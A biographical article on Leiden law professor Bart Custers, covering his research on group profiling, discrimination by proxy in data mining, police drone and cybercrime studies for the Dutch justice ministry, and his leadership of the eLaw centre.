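# Bart Custers: his career and work in law and data science

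## Education and doctoral research on group profiling

Bart Custers is a Dutch scholar of law and digital technology. He is Professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden University and heads eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. Earlier he worked as a management consultant, advised Dutch ministers of justice and led a research department at the WODC, the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice.

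Custers studied both applied physics and law, according to *Bart Custers appointed as the new chair Law and Data Science*, a 2019 notice from Leiden University. His Leiden staff page, *Bart Custers*, lists his degrees as MSc, LLM and PhD. The title page of his inaugural lecture, *Het recht van de toekomst* ("The law of the future", 2021), gives the equivalent Dutch titles "mr." (law graduate), "ir." (engineering graduate) and "dr." (doctorate). Neither the notice nor the biographical note in the lecture states where or when he earned the first two degrees.

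Custers received his doctorate from Tilburg University in 2004, according to *Bart Herman Maria Custers*, his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their supervisors. He had already been working on the subject there for some time when he gave a talk on data mining and group profiling on the internet at a workshop in Tilburg on 17 November 2000. Tilburg University's *International workshop Ethics and the Internet* lists him under the university's law school.

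### Data mining and group profiles

Data mining is an automated search for patterns and relations in large data sets. Unlike an ordinary database query, it can start without a specific question, such as how many patients over sixty came in with asthma last year. The software picks out combinations that occur unusually often in the records, and the analyst then works out what they mean.

In an encyclopedia entry, *Data Mining and Profiling* (2018), Custers describes data mining as the third of five steps: collecting data, preparing them, mining them, interpreting the result and deciding what to do with it. Three kinds of algorithm matter most for groups of people. Clustering groups similar records, classification sorts records into classes the analyst defined beforehand, and regression fits a mathematical function to the data, which is useful for predicting a value for a new person. Custers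 calls a pattern "knowledge" once it is interesting and certain enough by the user's own criteria. The pattern does not have to be causal. In one of the entry's examples, drivers of red cars have a higher risk of lung cancer than drivers of blue ones, and an insurer could act on this pattern without knowing why it holds.

Patterns about people form profiles. A personal profile describes one individual. The entry's example is John Smith, who is 47, married with three children, earns 75,000 euros a year and got two speeding fines last year. A group profile is a set of characteristics ascribed to a group, such as people who share a postcode, and often applied to each member. For example, a group profile might state that people in a postcode have a larger than average chance of asthma. It is much less clear what one can infer from this about a particular resident, and most of Custers's early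 work starts from that difficulty.

Anton Vedder, an ethicist in the law faculty at Tilburg who became one of Custers's supervisors, had already described the difficulty precisely in *Het einde van de individualiteit* ("The end of individuality"; Vedder, 1998). He compared a group profile to a sentence whose subject is the group, such as the staff of a certain supermarket, and whose predicate is the profile proper. The predicate can be distributive or non-distributive. "Received a bonus of 250 guilders last year" is distributive if it is true of every employee without reservation. "Run a raised risk of lung disease" is non-distributive because it describes chances and averages for the group and applies to an individual employee only as a member, so it can be true even if that employee has perfectly healthy lungs.

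Everyday language does not show whether a group profile is distributive or non-distributive. Vedder's example is the claim that breadwinners in one postcode earn more than breadwinners in another. If every breadwinner in the first earns more than any breadwinner in the second, the profile is distributive. If the claim compares only the two totals, it does not show how income is spread within either postcode. Usually, the only way to tell which kind of profile it is is to investigate the actual members of the group.

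An accurate group profile can still be wrong about many members of the group. Suppose that 30% of borrowers in a postcode default on their loans, compared with 10% nationally, and a lender therefore refuses everyone who lives there. For every 1,000 applicants, the lender avoids 300 bad loans but also turns away 700 people who would have repaid.

Vedder called this "brute pech" (brute bad luck) and contrasted it with the dumb luck of people who happen to belong to a group with good prospects. He thought the two do not balance, because people are often selected by group before they are assessed individually. In the lending case, a good payer from the bad postcode is rejected before the individual check, which a bad payer from a good postcode may still fail.

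He also pointed out that a person who is refused may notice little of this. An insurer with no duty to accept applicants can reject someone on postcode alone, without giving reasons or knowing anything else about them. Data mining makes the criterion even easier to hide. If an insurer finds that type of car correlates with life expectancy, it can ask applicants what they drive instead of asking medical questions.

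### The Sapporo paper

Before he defended his dissertation, Custers wrote about the problem for computer scientists in a short paper for the October 2003 Discovery Science conference in Sapporo, Japan. In *Effects of Unreliable Group Profiling by Means of Data Mining*, Custers (2003) wrote that people may be judged by group characteristics they do not have as individuals, and that this strongly affects both the advantages and the disadvantages of using profiles. He argued that better profiles help but solve only part of the problem.

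The loan case involves two separate errors. The 30% may be wrong because the sample was small or the records were bad, and more or cleaner data will reduce that error. The other error is applying a correct 30% to someone who would have paid. Cleaner data will not reduce this error, but a finer profile will. Payment history might split the 1,000 applicants into 250 people of whom 80% default and 750 of whom about 13% do. A lender that refuses only the 250 then wrongs 50 people instead of 700, though it also lends to 100 who will not pay. A critic of profiling has to admit that this is a very big improvement. The example also weakens the idea that the lender could simply judge each applicant as an individual, since a judgment based on payment history is still an inference from how other people with similar histories behaved.

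Custers's second step was to argue that even perfectly reliable profiles may lead to unjustifiable treatment. In another invented example, every carrier of some gene variant falls ill by fifty. The profile is distributive, and an insurer that refuses all carriers has misjudged nobody. The profile's accuracy does not settle whether people should lose access to insurance over something they were born with. Custers therefore looked for the broader solution in new ethical, legal and technological standards that take account of the harm particular kinds of information can do.

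### *The Power of Knowledge*

*The Power of Knowledge* (Custers, 2004), his dissertation of 22 October 2004, examines group profiling using medical data, where the case for profiling is about as strong as it can be. Epidemiologists study how disease spreads through populations, so they routinely produce group profiles. A profile can help them find out what causes a disease, how to recognise it, how it is likely to develop and which treatment works. For example, a researcher who discovers that residents of one area have more asthma may have found a source of pollution.

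But insurers, employers and banks can use the same finding as a criterion for policies, jobs and loans. The moral problem therefore lies more in moving information from one setting to another than in the research itself, and a rule that stopped the research would remove the benefit along with the harm. Custers similarly wrote in a later encyclopedia entry that many effects of group profiles count as advantages or disadvantages depending on the context and on who uses them.

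Selection is the most tangible of the harms in the dissertation. Custers added that the information may stigmatise people even when no one makes a decision about them, once it becomes common knowledge that people from a certain neighbourhood or family tend to have a certain illness. It may also disturb the people it describes, some of whom would rather not be told their life expectancy. He worried more generally that others increasingly judge people as members of groups, and he listed people with the same postcode, consumers of peanut butter and "DNA carriers" (presumably carriers of a particular variant). Nobody thinks of peanut butter eaters as a group with interests to defend, so they would have no association to complain through if an insurer began charging them more.

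In 2004, European law regulated the collection and processing of personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person. Custers claimed that this does not necessarily cover group profiles, and Vedder explains why in his article. For example, a hospital's patient records are personal data, so the law applies to them. An analyst then removes the names and mines what is left. The output, "30% of this postcode", is about nobody in particular, so it is no longer personal data in the strict sense. A company then applies the output to an applicant as though it were a fact about that applicant. The rights to inspect and correct one's data are of little help here, because the applicant's postcode is correct and the 30% is not a record about the applicant.

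Vedder thought existing privacy law was mostly adequate for distributive profiles. In these profiles a characteristic holds for every member of the group, so if the members are identifiable, the profile amounts to personal data about each of them. The gap in the law is therefore specific to non-distributive profiles, which are also the ones that misdescribe people.

Custers looked for legal remedies in data protection law, public health law and anti-discrimination law. Anti-discrimination law is useful here because it concerns how someone treats a person, whether or not the treatment was based on personal data. However, it protects only listed characteristics such as ethnicity and sex. A postcode is not listed, although it may stand in for a characteristic that is, which is known as discrimination by proxy and which Custers took up in later work. Vedder had suggested going further in insurance.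 Legislators or insurers could ban group risk profiles as a ground for selection, or society could stop selecting on health risk altogether because profiling had made it too objectionable. The second proposal addresses the underlying problem but costs more, since healthier policyholders would have to pay the difference.

The technical remedies in Custers's dissertation use cryptography to restrict the coupling of data and to limit how far data can identify people. Coupling means joining records about the same person from different files. If a hospital and a bank both file people under the same citizen number, anyone holding both files can join them and search for links between illness and debt. If each institution replaces the number with a code computed from its own secret key, people without the keys can no longer join the files by that number. A date of birth and a full postcode left in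 both files may still be enough to match many people. Limiting identifiability means that a researcher can work on the records without learning whose they are.

Restricting coupling can prevent a group profile from being created, because a pattern that connects illness to debt can only be found if both are in one data set. Limiting identifiability protects the individual patient, but anonymous records produce the same postcode figure, and because they are anonymous, data protection law does not cover the result. A hospital could therefore follow every privacy rule and still supply the 30% figure. This seems the best reason for Custers's insistence that ethics, law and technology have to supplement each other.

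In his inaugural lecture, Custers named Corien Prins, Anton Vedder and Henk van Tilborg as his supervisors and most important teachers. Prins is a legal scholar who works on information technology, Vedder is an ethicist, and van Tilborg is a mathematician known for cryptography. Their fields suggest that each guided one of the "ethical, legal and technological aspects" in the dissertation's subtitle, though Custers did not say in the lecture who had guided which part. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians, lists only van Tilborg as his supervisor.

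### Reception and later revision

Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions at about the same time. In *Ethical issues in web data mining*, Van Wel and Royakkers (2004) worried that companies mining people's behaviour on the web would judge them by group characteristics rather than individual merits. Researchers in FIDIS, a European research network on identity in the information society, also read Custers's dissertation. FIDIS's *Personalised Profiles and the Need for 'Ambient Law'* cites it for the technical point that data mining can detect patterns in clients' behaviour, but does not address its moral argument.

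One objection to this whole line of thought, including Vedder's article, is that employers, insurers and others have always judged people by their group. *Differences that make a difference*, an essay on fairness and computational profiling, describes statistical discrimination as "not new and not confined to computational profiling". It gives the example of an employer who passes over an ambitious young woman because women of her age leave careers for family reasons more often than men do. Vedder had anticipated this objection. He conceded that Dutch insurers had long based premiums on the burglary figures of whole clusters of provinces without protest, but replied that the scale had changed. Profiles had become cheap to make and more accurate, covered many more kinds of data, and described single postcodes rather than provinces.

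That reply is partly fair, but it is awkward to complain that profiles are more accurate while also complaining that they misjudge people. The legal half of the argument is stronger. If data protection law does not cover group profiles, that gap exists however long people have been generalising.

The dissertation's title treats a profile as knowledge that an analyst extracts from data. In *Profiling as inferred data*, Custers (2018) instead proposed treating profiles as new data. He called them inferred data, meaning information about a person that is predicted from other data, such as a credit score. The change matters because a predicted score can go back into the database and be used in the next prediction, so an early error can affect later ones. Once a company attaches the score to a named customer, it is also much harder to argue that the score is not data about that customer.

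## Government work and research on discrimination and policing, 2005 to 2016

### Consultancy, ministry and WODC

The year after his doctorate, Custers became a senior management consultant on information strategies. He stayed in consultancy until 2009, working at "a large consultancy firm", according to his Leiden University biography. He kept publishing while consulting, mostly on how banks and the state use data. In articles from 2006 and 2007, he discussed how risk profiles might help trace money meant for terrorists. He also wrote repeatedly about a Dutch plan to charge drivers by the kilometre, which raised privacy questions. In May 2006 he spoke at an expert meeting at the Ministry of Justice on the pitfalls of risk profiling and fraud detection, according to Leiden University's list of his talks.

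His newspaper articles from these years were more combative. Two of the titles in Leiden University's list of his publications translate as "Not every long beard is carrying a bomb" (2005) and "Cameras in trains are false security" (2008).

From 2009 to 2013 Custers was a senior policy adviser to successive ministers of justice. He then headed the research department on Crime, Law Enforcement and Sanctions at the WODC. His biography gives no starting date, but the order of the jobs suggests 2013. He left in 2016, and the journal that published his and Vergouw's *Technologie voor opsporing en handhaving* ("Technology for investigation and enforcement") that year described him as the department's former head. He also worked part-time at Leiden for some of this period, which is why his books from these years carry a Leiden affiliation.

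The WODC is part of the ministry, so its own researchers often study the policies of the minister they work for. It commissions the rest of its research from universities and other institutes. Its reports carry a notice that their contents do not necessarily reflect the minister's view. This notice protects the minister at least as much as the researchers, and it does not show how free the researchers are in practice.

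In 2008, before he joined the WODC and while he was still a consultant, Custers wrote *Security Applications for Converging Technologies* for the centre with seven others, including his former supervisor Anton Vedder. Converging technologies are combinations of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

### *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*

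Custers's best-known work on discrimination began outside the ministry. In 2009 NWO, the Dutch research council, started a programme on responsible innovation, in which lawyers and ethicists would work with engineers while a technology was still being developed. In *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, Custers (2013) described a habit the programme had to overcome. Engineers often say they only build a tool, which others may use well or badly, and users reply that they only use it as its makers intended.

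NWO funded a project by Custers and three colleagues on whether programmers could build legal and ethical rules into data mining algorithms. The aim was discrimination-aware data mining, which means designing algorithms whose results do not discriminate, instead of only removing sensitive data from the input. The team tested its ideas on public security data from police and justice departments. It also had to work out how to express legal rules in a form a computer can apply, and what this could teach people who draft legislation.

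The project was due to run for one year from October 2009, but the team kept going. Custers said that "things were far more complicated than everyone initially thought". The team had found that an algorithm could still produce possibly discriminating patterns after they deleted gender, ethnic background and nationality from the data.

NWO required the team to consult a panel of people from industry and government, and the panel then suggested a book for readers without a technical background. This became *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013). Custers edited it with Bart Schermer, a colleague in Leiden's law faculty, Toon Calders of the mathematics and computer science faculty at Eindhoven, and Tal Zarsky of the law faculty in Haifa. Its 19 chapters cover how data mining works, what can go wrong, and how technology, law, social norms and the market might help.

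### Why deleting ethnicity fails

Deleting ethnicity from the data does not prevent discrimination by proxy, in which another characteristic, such as a postcode, stands in for ethnicity. The classic case is redlining, in which American companies drew a red line on the map around neighbourhoods where they would not invest, many of them black inner-city areas. Custers pointed out that the law may treat the proxy differently from the characteristic behind it. An insurer may be free to choose the areas where it does business, even if anti-discrimination law would prohibit it from refusing the same people on sensitive grounds.

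A company can do this on purpose, but it can also happen unintentionally. Suppose a lender has had 200 applicants, 100 from an ethnic minority and 100 from the majority. Neighbourhood A had 80 minority and 20 majority applicants, and neighbourhood B had 20 minority and 80 majority applicants. In both neighbourhoods, staff accepted 80% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, although the two groups were equally creditworthy. The lender now deletes ethnicity from the data and trains an algorithm on these decisions.

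Staff accepted 40 of the 100 applicants from A and 70 of the 100 from B. If the algorithm uses these rates to accept anyone whose chance of acceptance was above half, it will accept everyone from B and nobody from A. Among 200 similar applicants next year, that admits 20% of the minority and 80% of the majority. The gap between the groups grows from 50 percentage points under prejudiced staff to 60 under the algorithm, even though the algorithm is not given applicants' ethnicity.

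If the lender also deletes the neighbourhood, a person's school, employer or first name may still carry much of the same information. Every deletion also removes something that might be relevant to the loan. And the lender can only identify proxies by comparing characteristics with ethnicity, which it has already deleted.

### Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination

The remedy is to keep ethnicity while designing the algorithm and leave it out when judging new applicants. Reweighing, a technique that Calders developed with colleagues in Eindhoven, is one way to do this. Staff accepted 110 of the 200 applicants, or 55%. Without prejudice they would have accepted about 55 people from each group, but they accepted 30 from the minority and 80 from the majority. Each accepted minority applicant therefore gets a weight of 55/30, or about 1.83, and each accepted majority applicant 55/80,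 or about 0.69. Refused applicants are weighted in the same way, with 0.64 for the minority and 2.25 for the majority.

In the reweighted data, the acceptance rate is 55% in both neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood therefore no longer predicts acceptance, and the algorithm has to use other information, such as payment history. The lender needed to know the ethnicity of the 200 past applicants to calculate the weights, but it does not need to ask new applicants for theirs.

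This works neatly because the example assumes that the two groups were equally creditworthy. If minority applicants had lower incomes and did default more often, reweighing would remove that difference along with the prejudice. Whether a lender should ignore such a difference is a legal and moral question that can't be settled with a formula. The team's plan to translate legal rules for computers was therefore harder than it sounds, because someone first has to decide which inequalities the rule is meant to correct.

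Police data pose a further problem because they depend on where officers patrol. Custers gave the example of a force that patrols only minority neighbourhoods. Its database will be full of minority suspects, so a search of it will find only minority criminals. Reweighing cannot do much about this, because the data do not include offences that nobody recorded elsewhere. To record those offences, the force would first have to change where it patrols.

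Custers returned to the subject in a 2016 article with the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė. The article concludes, in the opening words of its title, that "using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination". In a newspaper article that June, he defended the legal ban on ethnic profiling. The two positions are consistent, because officials can use data on ethnicity to check a rule for discrimination without selecting people by ethnicity.

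Custers criticizes the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, for making it harder to check whether an algorithm treats people fairly. Article 9 prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. But a lender that relies on consent will have gaps in its data wherever applicants refuse, and the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

Collecting customers' ethnicity to check an algorithm for discrimination puts their privacy at risk. A lender that has never known its customers' ethnicity would have to start asking, and someone could then steal the data or use it for the very discrimination it was supposed to prevent. Custers's own dissertation lends this concern some weight, since much of it is about information that causes harm after moving from one setting to another. The remedy is still defensible, because a lender can reduce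 the risk by checking the algorithm on a sample and keeping the sensitive data away from the staff who decide on loans. But the risk does rule out a general licence to collect ethnicity in the name of fairness.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, took roughly this middle course. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The Act's 2026 amendment grew out of a European Commission proposal to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

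### From limiting access to checking use

The argument about ethnicity was part of a larger change in Custers's thinking. In his dissertation he had looked to cryptography to restrict the linking of files and make people harder to identify. By 2013 he thought such limits were becoming too hard to enforce, because anyone can copy and share data, and databases are increasingly linked. In *The way forward*, the book's closing chapter, Custers, Calders and colleagues listed access controls, anonymity and purpose specification (the rule that an organisation must state in advance what it will use data for) among the measures that were increasingly failing. The editors wanted more attention to how organisations use data, and therefore to transparency and accountability.

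This proposal has a gap, because accountability after the fact depends on someone noticing the harm. The editors worried about new groups that data mining might create. Like the peanut butter eaters in Custers's dissertation, such groups are unlikely to complain, so inspectors would have to look for the harm themselves. Limits on data collection, though imperfect, do not depend on a victim coming forward.

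### Policing technology

At the same time, Custers was studying how the police use technology. His 2012 article *Technology in Policing* examined how widely police forces and other investigating organisations in the Netherlands used wiretapping, fingerprints, DNA research, linked databases, data mining and profiling, cameras and network analysis, and how satisfied they were with each. It also described the legal, technical and organisational obstacles they faced and the new technologies they found most promising.

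In *Promising policing technologies*, Custers and Vergouw (2015) put similar questions to 46 police forces and other law enforcement agencies in 11 countries. Respondents complained mainly of too little money and too little available technology. Half did not evaluate whether particular technologies worked, and one in four had no clear success story. The article's abstract does not mention a commissioner.

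The second pair of findings makes the first hard to interpret, because an agency that has never measured what its cameras achieve cannot really know that it needs more of them. Custers and Vergouw concluded that there is very little information on whether policing technologies work. The technologies may still be effective, but a survey of the agencies themselves could not have settled the question. The survey covered 46 agencies in 11 countries, or about four per country, which is too few to support much comparison between countries.

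### Drones

The drone study began with a motion by Schouw and Segers, members of the lower house of parliament, which the house passed in 2013. It asked the government to have unmanned aircraft investigated. In February 2014 the minister of security and justice promised to include a list of questions from parliament's research agenda in the study. According to the research plan, *Plan van aanpak*, the WODC's own researchers would do the work. Because the police were developing their own drone policy at the time, the plan also included someone involved in that policy on the committee supervising the study.

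For *Het gebruik van drones* ("The use of drones", 2015), Custers, Oerlemans and Vergouw studied literature, legislation and case law, interviewed 17 people in depth and had shorter conversations with about as many others. The interviewees included drone makers, commercial users, security organisations and experts on privacy, criminal law and aviation law. Custers and his co-authors also compared Dutch rules with those of Belgium, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, but only on selected points.

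Parliament had asked whether drones were useful and necessary, but the report covers "opportunities" and threats instead. The authors also dropped the question whether other countries' rules were proportionate, because they thought nobody could answer it. They stressed that they were not judging which uses of drones were desirable. This is a reasonable limit for civil servants, but it gave parliament little help in choosing among the many uses the report listed.

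The opportunities included inspecting dykes, finding cannabis farms with heat sensors, and recording crime scenes without trampling the evidence. The threats included crashes, drones deliberately flown at people, and spying. The authors also warned of function creep, where an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses them for another. A drone inspecting a dyke may also film the gardens beside it.

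They found that the rules were far stricter for professionals than for hobbyists, even when both flew the same drone. A business or public body needed an exemption from a general ban on flying, with conditions such as insurance and training, and had to stay below 120 metres. It also needed provincial permission and had to file a notice to other airspace users before a flight. A hobbyist with a drone under 25 kilos needed no exemption and could fly up to 300 metres by day, within sight and away from people and buildings. That ceiling was out of line with those in the other countries compared.

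Commercial users found the permission and notice requirements unnecessary, while other interviewees pointed to the danger to air traffic and people below. Custers and colleagues suggested that the government consider lighter rules for drones under five or seven kilos, though they noted that weight is not the only thing that makes a drone dangerous. They also recommended privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation assesses the privacy risks beforehand, and a duty to evaluate new rules afterwards. They expected the number of drones to grow so fast that individual permits would become unworkable. They compared drones with early cars, which eventually got road markings, number plates and insurance, and thought drones might need equivalents in the longer run.

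The cabinet replied on 2 March 2015 in *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)* (2015), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. It wanted to give professional users more freedom to fly drones, starting with the police, fire brigade and other emergency services, which wanted to fly over buildings and crowds and after dark. The letter also cited a trade association's estimate that there were 60,000 to 70,000 recreational drones in the Netherlands. The police aviation department had received 58 reports about drones in 2014, up from 20 the year before.

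The ministers judged that existing law protected privacy well enough for current use, partly because the WODC report gave no indication otherwise. That judgment relies too heavily on the report, because the researchers had described the study as exploratory, had not carried out a full privacy impact assessment, and had warned that privacy rules can be hard to enforce. The ministers did accept that wider use might require extra safeguards, and planned an assessment for that case.

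Custers was less neutral outside the report. In August 2015 he and Jan-Jaap Oerlemans, one of his co-authors, wrote a newspaper article whose title translates as "Don't ban drones, regulate them". He then edited *The Future of Drone Use* (2016), an English-language book on the ethics and law of drone use. He wrote its opening and closing chapters himself and co-wrote the one on drone technology.

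### Bitcoin and the profits of cybercrime

Custers's other large WODC study from this period was *Cybercrime en witwassen* ("Cybercrime and money laundering", 2016), which he wrote with Oerlemans, Ronald Pool and R. Cornelisse. It covers the profits of banking malware and ransomware and the role of bitcoin and online services in laundering them. Custers had presented the subject to the WODC's advisory council in November 2015, and the centre published the study in the same series as the drone report.

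Banking malware manipulates a victim's online transfers so that the stolen money arrives in an ordinary bank account. The bank can freeze the money and the police can ask who owns the account, so criminals need to get the money out quickly. They may use money mules, who lend out their accounts and withdraw the cash, or buy bitcoin with the money.

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often in bitcoin. Bitcoin lets the criminal receive the money without a bank account, but every payment remains visible in a public ledger. A mixing service can pool many users' coins and pay out different ones, which makes the trail harder to follow. Most criminals eventually want to spend the money at a shop or an exchange, which gives investigators another chance to identify them. In the same year, Custers, Oerlemans and Pool wrote a separate article for *Strafblad*, a Dutch criminal law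 journal, on how ransom payments are laundered.

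## Appointments at Leiden and the leadership of eLaw

### From part-time work to a chair

Custers started working part-time at Leiden University in about 2011, while he was still advising ministers of justice. In his inaugural lecture of May 2021, he said he had come to the university ten years earlier. By 2016, the year he left the WODC, he was an associate professor and head of research at eLaw. He still had that position in February 2019, when he joined the council that advises on Leiden's extracurricular honours programmes, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers appointed in the Honours Council*.

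On 1 July 2019 he became Professor of Law and Data Science. The chair involves both studying how the law should regulate data science and using data science in legal work. Leiden University took the regulatory questions to include criminal law and human rights as well as liability, consumer and competition law. The legal work involves treating legislation, case law and other legal documents as data for computer analysis. Custers calls this material legal big data. Researchers might use it to predict the outcome of lawsuits, search case law faster or find out whether a rule works.

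The two tasks overlap more than described. Suppose a model trained on past dismissal cases gives an employee a 30% chance of winning. A researcher can use the model to study which facts sway judges. But the 30% is also a group profile, so it does not show which employees would win. If lawyers advise everyone with a similar case to give up, the cases that would have succeeded never reach a court, and the next version of the model cannot learn from them.

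The appointment made Custers the first professor in SAILS, Leiden's programme for AI research across all its faculties. The university's executive board funds the programme, and the university medical centre also takes part. According to Leiden University's *First SAILS Professor appointed*, SAILS covers the ethical and social questions that AI raises as well as the technology, and the university planned to appoint six more professors. Custers also coordinates the programme for the law faculty. Working with other faculties suits the subject, since his earlier project on discrimination relied on computer scientists for its main technical results.

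He gave his inaugural lecture on 21 May 2021, almost two years after the appointment. Dutch professors formally accept a chair by giving such a lecture. Part of the audience watched online. The people he thanked for their role in the appointment included Tal Zarsky, his co-editor on the 2013 book on discrimination, and Frans Leeuw, with whom he had written a 2017 article on legal big data.

### eLaw before Custers

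The idea behind eLaw is older than the department. In 1973 the legal scholar Hans Franken gave an inaugural lecture in Rotterdam on how judges work. He argued that they measure how similar cases are as well as explain rules. A computer could help by comparing large numbers of rulings and producing a model for new cases. In Leiden University's *Four decades of eLaw*, Franken recalls that he wanted models to help courts treat people equally, not a robot judge.

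A judge could use such a model to see the usual range of sentences for an offence and explain any departure from it. But the model would also carry over any prejudice in the earlier rulings, as happens with past loan decisions.

In the early 1980s Aernout Schmidt started a course on law and computer science at Leiden University. He developed it with others, including Corien Prins, who later supervised Custers's doctorate in Tilburg. Leiden's law and technology department, the oldest in the Netherlands, followed in 1985. National research funding arrived in the early 1990s, and Franken estimates that the field produced more than 140 books across seven faculties, about 30 of them dissertations.

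Custers has said that the founders already hoped to find patterns in court cases, or even predict their outcomes, but lacked the technology. The data science part of his chair is therefore quite close to Franken's original plan.

The staff now include philosophers, ethicists, social scientists and people with a technical background as well as lawyers. They teach students at every level from secondary school to postgraduate, on subjects such as data protection, AI regulation, cybersecurity and children's rights online. Custers compares AI tools in education to a calculator, which helps with maths but will not get a student through an advanced exam. The comparison understates the problem, because a chatbot can write a student's whole essay.

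### Simone van der Hof and the handover

Simone van der Hof, Professor of Law and Digital Technologies and a specialist in children's rights in the digital world, built much of the present department. She came to Leiden in 2011 and soon began developing the Advanced Master in Law and Digital Technologies, which attracts students from around the world. She became head of the department not long after Custers arrived. In his inaugural lecture he credited her with building up the team and said he had never expected to lead it himself.

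The sources do not say when he took over. In February 2019 the university still described him as director of research, and by 21 May 2021 he was leading the team. Van der Hof became academic director of eLaw's parent institute on 1 January 2020, according to Leiden University's *Institute for the Interdisciplinary Study of the Law*. A handover at that time would have been natural, but the university does not connect the two events.

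Van der Hof ran the institute until 1 September 2024, when Bastiaan Rijpkema succeeded her, as the faculty announced in Leiden University's *New Academic Director at Institute for the Interdisciplinary Study of the Law* (2024). During Custers's first years as head of his department, his predecessor therefore ran the institute it belonged to. He seems to have welcomed this, and said in 2021 that he was glad he could still go to her for advice.

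The booklet of his lecture lists him as "directeur" of eLaw, and the university's English pages list him as its head. These appear to be two names for the same job. His university profile still listed him as head in March 2026.

### Doctoral candidates

Custers supervises doctoral research as part of the job. In 2021 he thanked two candidates who had finished and eleven who were still working on their doctorates. At least four people completed doctorates under him between April 2024 and May 2026, each with at least one other supervisor.

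In *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (2024), Andreas Häuselmann examined technologies such as emotion recognition and devices that turn brain activity into text. These technologies infer intimate information that people never disclosed, as when a camera labels a face "angry". Häuselmann concluded that the EU should adjust its existing rules and does not need a new legal framework.

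The other three appear in the Leiden University law faculty's list of doctorates, *Gerealiseerde promoties*. L. Louis wrote about technology that persuades people to follow rules and how the police might use it. K. Heidary did empirical research on online price discrimination, where a shop charges customers different prices for the same product. O. Tuazon studied whether forensic genetic genealogy is compatible with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

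In March 2023, Custers gave interviews about forensic genetic genealogy, which Dutch prosecutors wanted to try on unsolved murders. Investigators using this method compare DNA from a crime scene with an ancestry database to find distant relatives of an unknown suspect, then use family records to try to identify the suspect. The method poses a difficulty for any law based on individual consent, because people who upload their DNA may also expose relatives who never agreed to it.

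Marc van der Ham, an external doctoral candidate at eLaw, worked on serious cybercrime, which Custers had studied at the WODC. Leiden University's *Cybercriminelen blijven buiten beeld* (2026) does not name Van der Ham's supervisor, although a "Marc" was among the candidates Custers thanked in 2021. Van der Ham found that companies often call a security firm first after a hack. The firm repairs the damage, and the police may never learn of the attack.

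He proposed three duties for large hosting, cloud and network companies. They would have to report attacks that could disrupt society and collect digital traces for the police; store and analyse network data about a specific incident; and help the police get into a server when there are good indications that criminals use it. He defends the last duty partly on privacy grounds. Many customers may rent virtual spaces on one physical server, and the police might have to copy all of it, whereas the hosting company can pick out the relevant space. This is persuasive if the suspicion is sound, but a mistaken suspicion would lead the company to help the police search an innocent customer, so someone independent should probably check the evidence first.

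### Data reuse, the anniversary and the special issue

Before he led the department, Custers worked on EUDECO, a European project on data reuse, which means using data again after its original purpose, often in another organisation. A navigation company might collect drivers' locations to warn them about traffic jams and later sell the data to a city planning a road. Whether people call this reuse or function creep depends largely on whether they expect to benefit. His WODC report on drones had called much the same thing function creep and treated it as a danger.

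Custers's articles on the subject include a 2016 taxonomy of data reuse, written with Helena Ursic, one of the two candidates who had finished by 2021. In 2019 he, Ursic and Michael Friedewald proposed a tool for assessing the legal and ethical effects of data reuse in advance. The tool applies the idea behind a privacy impact assessment to the moment when data change purpose. This timing is sensible because the organisation that first collected the data could not have assessed a use nobody had thought of yet.

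eLaw celebrated its fortieth anniversary with a conference on 2 April 2025, and that week the Dutch legal magazine *Mr.* named Custers, as head of the department, its "Mr. of the Week". In the interview, which Leiden University's *Bart Custers Named Mr. of the Week* summarises, he said that IT law does not fit the usual division into public, private and criminal law. At the conference, a panel of department heads from other law faculties discussed what this means for the subject's place in a law school.

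An accident with a self-driving car shows what he means. The victim's claim falls under liability law, a prosecution under criminal law, and the car's camera footage under data protection law. A lawyer needs to know how the car's software works before applying any of the three, and a department that includes technologists can teach that. This is a better argument for eLaw than the number of fields involved, since building sites and hospitals also involve several fields of law, and few law schools have a department for each.

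The department's board had organised an earlier conference, "Law and/versus Technologies", in June 2024. The conference led to a special issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*, the journal that had published both of Custers's articles on policing technology. The board edited nine contributions on subjects including AI governance, disinformation, manipulative web design and remedies for people harmed by AI. Custers, Van der Hof and three other board members wrote the editorial, which completed the issue in 2026, according to Leiden University's *eLaw publishes editorial for CLSR Special Issue on Law and Technology*.

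### Expert in the press

Custers has given interviews since at least 2002. Leiden University lists dozens of them, ranging from the BBC's reporting on Uber's internal files to a newspaper article on getting rid of spam. Since he became professor, many have been about public bodies that gather information on citizens without clear authority.

The best-known case concerned the NCTV, the Dutch National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism. The government set it up in 2004 to coordinate the exchange of information between agencies, but it also wrote its own analyses. On 9 April 2021 the newspaper *NRC* revealed that NCTV staff had used fake accounts to follow people on social media. According to Security Management's *NCTV gebruikte nepaccounts op sociale media om burgers te volgen*, a preacher from Almere appeared several times in a weekly report sent to municipalities, the police and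 foreign security services.

Custers told *NRC* that using a fake account is undercover work, which the NCTV had no legal power to do. If the government follows people without authority, he said, "you get a police state". A press summary from the Dutch health ministry (VWS) also quotes Jan-Jaap Oerlemans, his former co-author at the WODC and by then a professor of intelligence and law in Utrecht. Oerlemans said that an official who looks at someone's profile very regularly is following that person, and that if society wanted officials to have that power, parliament would have to put it in law.

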